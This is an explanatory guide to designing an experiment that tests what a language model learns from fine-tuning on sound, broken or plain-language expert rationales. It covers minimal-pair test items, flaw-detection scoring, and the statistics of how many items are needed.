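A developer who has 2,000 expert rationales on ethical and historical questions could find out what a model learns from them with a single experiment. The developer trains four copies of one model on the same questions and varies only the text that follows each question. For Maya's case, the copies would read:

| Copy | Training text | What the copy reads at step 3 |
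|---|---|---|
| A | Sound expert rationales | "Tom has refused to stop driving and nobody else knows, so Maya cannot both keep her promise and protect the children." |
| B | The same rationales with the key inference broken | "Telling the employer would make certain that Tom does not drive, so Maya cannot both keep her promise and protect the children." |
| C | Verdicts only | Nothing, because the whole text is "She may tell the employer." |
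| D | The sound reasoning in plain words | "Tom won't stop, and no one else knows. If Maya keeps quiet, the children stay in danger." |

A and B share their style, length and verdicts, so a difference in their scores should come from the key inference. A and D contain the same inference in different registers. C shows how much a model can learn from the verdicts alone. The untrained model takes the same tests twice, once with only the question and once with a few sound example rationales in its prompt.

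Two training runs on identical data can end with different scores, so the developer should train each copy at least three times. The training questions should exclude interpretation, so that the interpretation items in the test show whether the training carries over to a new subject.

The developer should also test the copies straight after fine-tuning, because later reinforcement learning can hide the harm done by bad reasoning in the training data. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model on math solutions and put errors into a growing share of them. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with no errors to 13.8% when every solution had one. Reinforcement learning with known answers then raised accuracy to about 60%, however many solutions had contained errors.

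### Breaking one inference and nothing else

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant controlled errors in formal logic. They start from a chain of steps that a program has verified, alter one step, and recompute the later steps as if the altered one were true. For most kinds of error, the program then checks whether the altered step still follows from the earlier ones, and discards the example if it does. They therefore know where and how each bad chain first goes wrong.

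Several of their error types have counterparts in Maya's case:

- **Converse error.** If telling is the only way to protect the children, then telling will protect them. The altered step 3 runs this backward, from "telling will protect them" to "telling is the only way."
- **Missing prerequisite.** The rationale goes from the danger straight to "Maya cannot do both" without first establishing that Tom has refused to stop.
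- **Dropped condition.** "Maya may tell if Tom refuses to stop and nobody else can stop him. Tom has refused, so she may tell."
- **Circular reference.** Maya must break her promise because she cannot do both, and she cannot do both because she must break her promise.

Copy B's rationales should contain a mixture of these mistakes, since a copy shown the same mistake 2,000 times may learn only that one.

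When Chi and Wang recompute the later steps, the conclusion can change. Copy B has to keep the expert's verdict, so an editor gives the broken step the same ending as the original. No program can verify a moral argument, so two ethicists who haven't seen the original should read each edited rationale and name the first step that fails. The developer keeps the rationale only if both name the altered step.

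Editors can reliably add a specific flaw to a rationale without making it incoherent. *Critical or Compliant?* planted flaws in moral rationales, and two annotators confirmed the intended flaw in 95.8% of cases. They found an unintended flaw in 3.3% and judged 97.5% of the rationales still coherent.

The edits must also preserve the style. In the same study, readers reported an error in 50.4% of rationales with a hedged tone but only 40.5% of those with a confident one, so an editor who drops a "perhaps" may also change how often readers report errors. The developer can test for this by giving a simple program only the sentence lengths, hedges and connecting words of each rationale. If the program can distinguish A's rationales from B's much more often than chance, their styles still differ and the editors need to revise them.

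### Pairs that differ in one fact

Each item in the main test is a minimal pair plus a third version that changes only an irrelevant detail. The history and interpretation examples below are invented, as is Maya's case.

| | Ethics | History | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | May Maya tell Tom's employer? | Could news of a bread riot have led the council to repeal the bread tax on 12 May? | A narrator calls Mr. Pell "the most honest man in the county." Is she being ironic? |
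| Original | Tom refuses to stop driving | The news reached the council on 10 May | She has just watched him mark a deck of cards |
| Relevant change | Tom has agreed to stop and handed over his keys | The news reached the council on 14 May | She has just watched him return a lost purse |
| Irrelevant change | Tom drives in the north of the town, not the south | The news came by boat, not by road | She was watching from the garden, not the hall |
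| Right answers, in that order | Yes, no, yes | Yes, no, yes | Yes, no, yes |
| Bad argument that fits every version | Telling would keep Tom off the road | The repeal gave the rioters what they wanted | The praise is too extravagant to be sincere |

A model that relies on the bad argument will give the same answer to every version. The irrelevant change identifies a model that has only learned to switch its answer whenever something changes. May and the Google DeepMind researchers propose a similar test. UAB Reporter explains that a lie to one's spouse is usually more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday instead of a Tuesday.

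People who reject step 4 would answer "no" to every version of Maya's case, so the question should include that step as an assumption: "Suppose that preventing deaths outweighs keeping a promise when a person cannot do both. May Maya tell?" The answer then depends on step 3. This makes the item checkable, but the test can't measure how well a model weighs lives against promises.

A copy gets credit for an item only if it answers all three versions correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of scoring for language tests, where experts made small edits that usually changed the right answer. A model that always answers "yes" would get two thirds of the versions right but earn no credit, and one that guesses "yes" or "no" at random would get credit for an eighth of the items.

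Gardner and colleagues also recommend that experts write the edits without looking at a model's answers, because the test might otherwise target that model's quirks. They warn that such a test can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every possible variation.

Other people then have to check the items. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked five annotators to judge pairs of short phrases without knowing what each pair was for. They kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the version intended as better and at least four identified the intended kind of standard, such as a moral one. They set this rule before collecting ratings, and 227 of 242 pairs passed.

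The details meant to be irrelevant need checking too, because a detail can matter more than its author expects. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a language model added such details to the dilemmas, and two experts agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant.

Some verdicts will change at random even when an item is perfect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that trivial edits changed 7.5% of moral verdicts, but verdicts also changed 4% to 13% of the time when models received the same text again. The developer should therefore ask about each version several times. All versions should also have the same narrator, since retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

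### Flaws, false premises and rewritten essays

The second measure is whether a copy can find a planted flaw. Each copy reads a mixture of sound and broken rationales for new cases, and either names the first step that fails or reports that there is none. A copy could find every flaw by objecting to everything, so the score should be

$$\text{flaw score} = \text{share of flaws found} - \text{share of sound rationales wrongly faulted}.$$

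*Critical or Compliant?* shows how much a prompt's wording can change a judge model's results. When asked a general question about errors, the judge caught 31% of omissions and wrongly faulted 20% of sound rationales. When the prompt listed the possible types of error, it caught 79% of omissions with the same rate of false alarms. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly faulted half of the sound rationales. The flaw scores, which subtract the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, are 11, 59 and 40 points, so the second prompt did best even though the third caught more omissions. Every copy must receive the same prompt, or the comparison will partly measure the wording.

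Finding the wrong step is harder than noticing that something is wrong. On Chi and Wang's data, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the chains.

The developer should remove the verdict from these rationales. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct mathematical reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a model with 14 billion and about 1% for one with 32 billion. A small copy might similarly accept or reject a rationale because of its last line.

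Some of the flaws should be real, such as those experts have marked in student essays. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to correct planted errors learned to do so reliably but didn't get better at correcting their own.

A third measure puts a false premise in the question. After the version in which Tom has handed over his keys, the developer asks, "Since Tom refuses to stop driving, may Maya tell his employer?" A good answer corrects the premise. The developer also asks this after the original story, where the premise is true, so a copy that contradicts every question gains nothing. In a variation, the story never mentions whether Tom has agreed to stop, and a good answer points out that this missing fact matters. *Discerning What Matters* criticizes existing tests for rarely checking whether a model recognizes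 that it needs more information.

Finally, experts grade essays on open questions without knowing which model wrote them. A separate model first rewrites all the essays in the same plain style and at about the same length. It is told not to add or remove claims, but it might still repair a bad argument, so the developer should first test it on rationales with planted flaws and check that the flaws survive. Other experts grade the original essays. If copy A's essays beat the untrained model's by 1.2 points out of 10 before rewriting and 0.2 points afterward, most of A's advantage came from style.

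None of these measures shows whether a copy's written reasons produced its verdict, which needs separate faithfulness tests.

### What each result would look like

If training taught the model to reason, drew out an existing ability, or taught only form, the scores should differ as follows:

| Comparison | Taught reasoning | Drew out an ability | Taught only form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and the untrained model | A well ahead | A well ahead | About equal |
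| A and the untrained model with demonstrations | A well ahead | About equal | About equal |
| A and B | A ahead | A ahead or about equal | About equal |
| A and D | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| A's lead in expert grades after rewriting | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Interpretation items | A ahead | A ahead | About equal |

The comparison between A and B is hardest to predict if training draws out an ability the model already has. Broken rationales might still help in that case, as math solutions with wrong answers did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

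Here are three invented sets of scores on the minimal-pair items:

| Percentage of items right (invented) | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55 | 55 | 58 |
| Untrained model with demonstrations | 57 | 70 | 59 |
| A: sound rationales | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| B: broken rationales | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| C: verdicts only | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| D: plain words | 71 | 71 | 60 |

In results 1 and 2, breaking the inference lowers scores by 14 points, while changing the register lowers them by 1. The copies evidently learned from the content of the reasoning, and scholarly prose added almost nothing. In result 3, the sound rationales helped no more than the broken ones, and neither helped much more than verdicts alone. If experts also preferred A's essays until somebody rewrote them, A probably learned only the form.

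Results 1 and 2 have the same scores for all four trained copies, so only the untrained model can separate them. A useful number is the share of A's improvement that demonstrations achieve without any training:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{untrained with demonstrations} - \text{untrained}}{A - \text{untrained}}$$

In result 1, this fraction is (57 − 55) / (72 − 55), or 12%, which suggests that training taught the model something. In result 2, it is (70 − 55) / (72 − 55), or 88%, which suggests that training mostly drew out an existing ability.

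A better prompt might have raised a low share, so the developer should try many sets of demonstrations on practice questions, use the best set in the real test, and report how many sets they tried.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose one copy would get 50% of all possible items right and another would get 60%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If each copy answers its own set of independent items, the number of items per copy is

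$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. A larger difference takes fewer items to detect. For the gap between 72% and 58% in the first invented result, 179 items per copy would be enough.

If the four copies and the two versions of the untrained model each needed 385 items of their own, experts would have to write 2,310. They can write far fewer if every model answers the same items, which also makes the comparison more precise. Some items are easy for every copy and others are hard for every copy, so they reveal nothing about which copy is better. What matters is how often exactly one of two copies is right. If $b$ is the share of items that only the better copy gets right, and $c$ is the share that only the weaker copy gets right,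 the total number of items is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,b + c - (b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}.$$

The difference between the two copies is still 10 points in each row below:

| Only the better copy is right | Only the weaker copy is right | Items needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 385 |
| 20% | 10% | 228 |
| 15% | 5% | 150 |

In the first row, one copy's success on an item is independent of the other's, so testing both on the same items makes the comparison no more precise. Copies of the same model will probably succeed and fail on many of the same items, as in the lower rows.

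Asking each question several times also helps the test detect smaller differences. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example with 198 shared questions, where the smallest difference the test could reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly reports that the smallest significant difference on a coding test falls from 11 points to 8 when models share questions, and to between 2 and 4 when the researchers also average repeated answers.

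However, repeated answers don't count as extra items, and neither do ten variations on Maya's case. A copy that reasons badly about promises may fail all ten for the same reason. Miller found that standard errors could be three times larger when the calculation accounted for related questions. The developer should treat all the variations on a case as one cluster and write a few hundred different cases.

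Showing that A and D are equally good is harder than showing that A is better than B. With 385 separate items each, scores of 72% and 71% would leave a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. The developer should decide before the test how small a difference counts as no difference, perhaps 5 points, and claim equality only if the whole range of plausible values for the difference falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that sets such limits in advance and also compares a model with itself to see how large a difference can arise when there is no real one. The developer could do the same by comparing separate training runs of copy A. If those runs differ by 6 points, a 5-point lead over copy B would be little evidence that A is better, however many items the test contains.

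### How the plan can mislead

**Experts may disagree about the items.** Suppose a yes-or-no item has no right answer and five experts choose at random. At least four will still choose the intended answer 19% of the time, so some bad items will pass a four-out-of-five rule. Requiring four experts to agree on the original version and, separately, on the version with the relevant change lowers this to about 3.5%. But a strict rule removes difficult items along with bad ones. If the experts reject 6% of the ethics items and 40% of the interpretation items, the interpretation score will cover only the easier items. The developer should report how many items the experts rejected in each subject, and give the scores on those items separately.

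**Broken rationales may teach mistakes.** If A scores 60%, B scores 46%, and both C and the untrained model score 59%, the gap between A and B is 14 points, as in the first invented result, but mostly because B has learned to reason badly. The sound rationales hardly helped A. This is a realistic danger, because Misra and colleagues found that wrong steps lowered accuracy in arithmetic even when the final answers in the training data were right. The developer should therefore credit A's rationales only if A also beats C and the untrained model.

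A model can also learn from a broken version of Maya's rationale, because three of its four steps are still sound. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on math solutions that a stronger model had written. Solutions with wrong final answers improved the models more than correct solutions written by people did. The researchers suggest this was partly because many of the steps were valid. If A scored 72%, B 71% and C 59%, the rationales would have taught or drawn out something useful that didn't depend on the key inference.

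**Plain words may be easier to learn.** Chandra and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase people's correct solutions, making them more like model-written text. Training on the paraphrases worked better than training on the originals. Copy D could therefore beat copy A because its text is more familiar, or match it despite having lost something in the rewriting. To guard against this, the developer can have the same language model write the final text for A, B and D, in a scholarly register for A and B and a plain one for D. The developer can also measure the untrained model's average loss on each set. A much lower loss on D would be a warning that its text is more familiar.

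**A judge model may prefer one style.** In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judge models compared formatted answers with plain prose that had the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that writing style also influences how models rate research ideas. Human experts should therefore grade the essays. If there are too many for them to grade alone, the developer should test a judge model by giving it the same argument in A's style and in D's, and use the model only if its scores barely change.

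**The test may be in the training data.** Training data includes the well-known moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so the trolley problem is useless here. New items can also leak if an expert drafts them with a chatbot whose conversations later become training data, or if the developer reuses them after publishing the results. Leaks can hide a real difference between copies by raising every score, even if they don't favor one copy. Someone outside the training team should keep the items, as with questions whose answers are withheld. That person could hold back a third of them for a later test and write a fresh version of each published item with new names, places and facts. A copy that does well on the published version but badly on the fresh one has probably memorized the answer.
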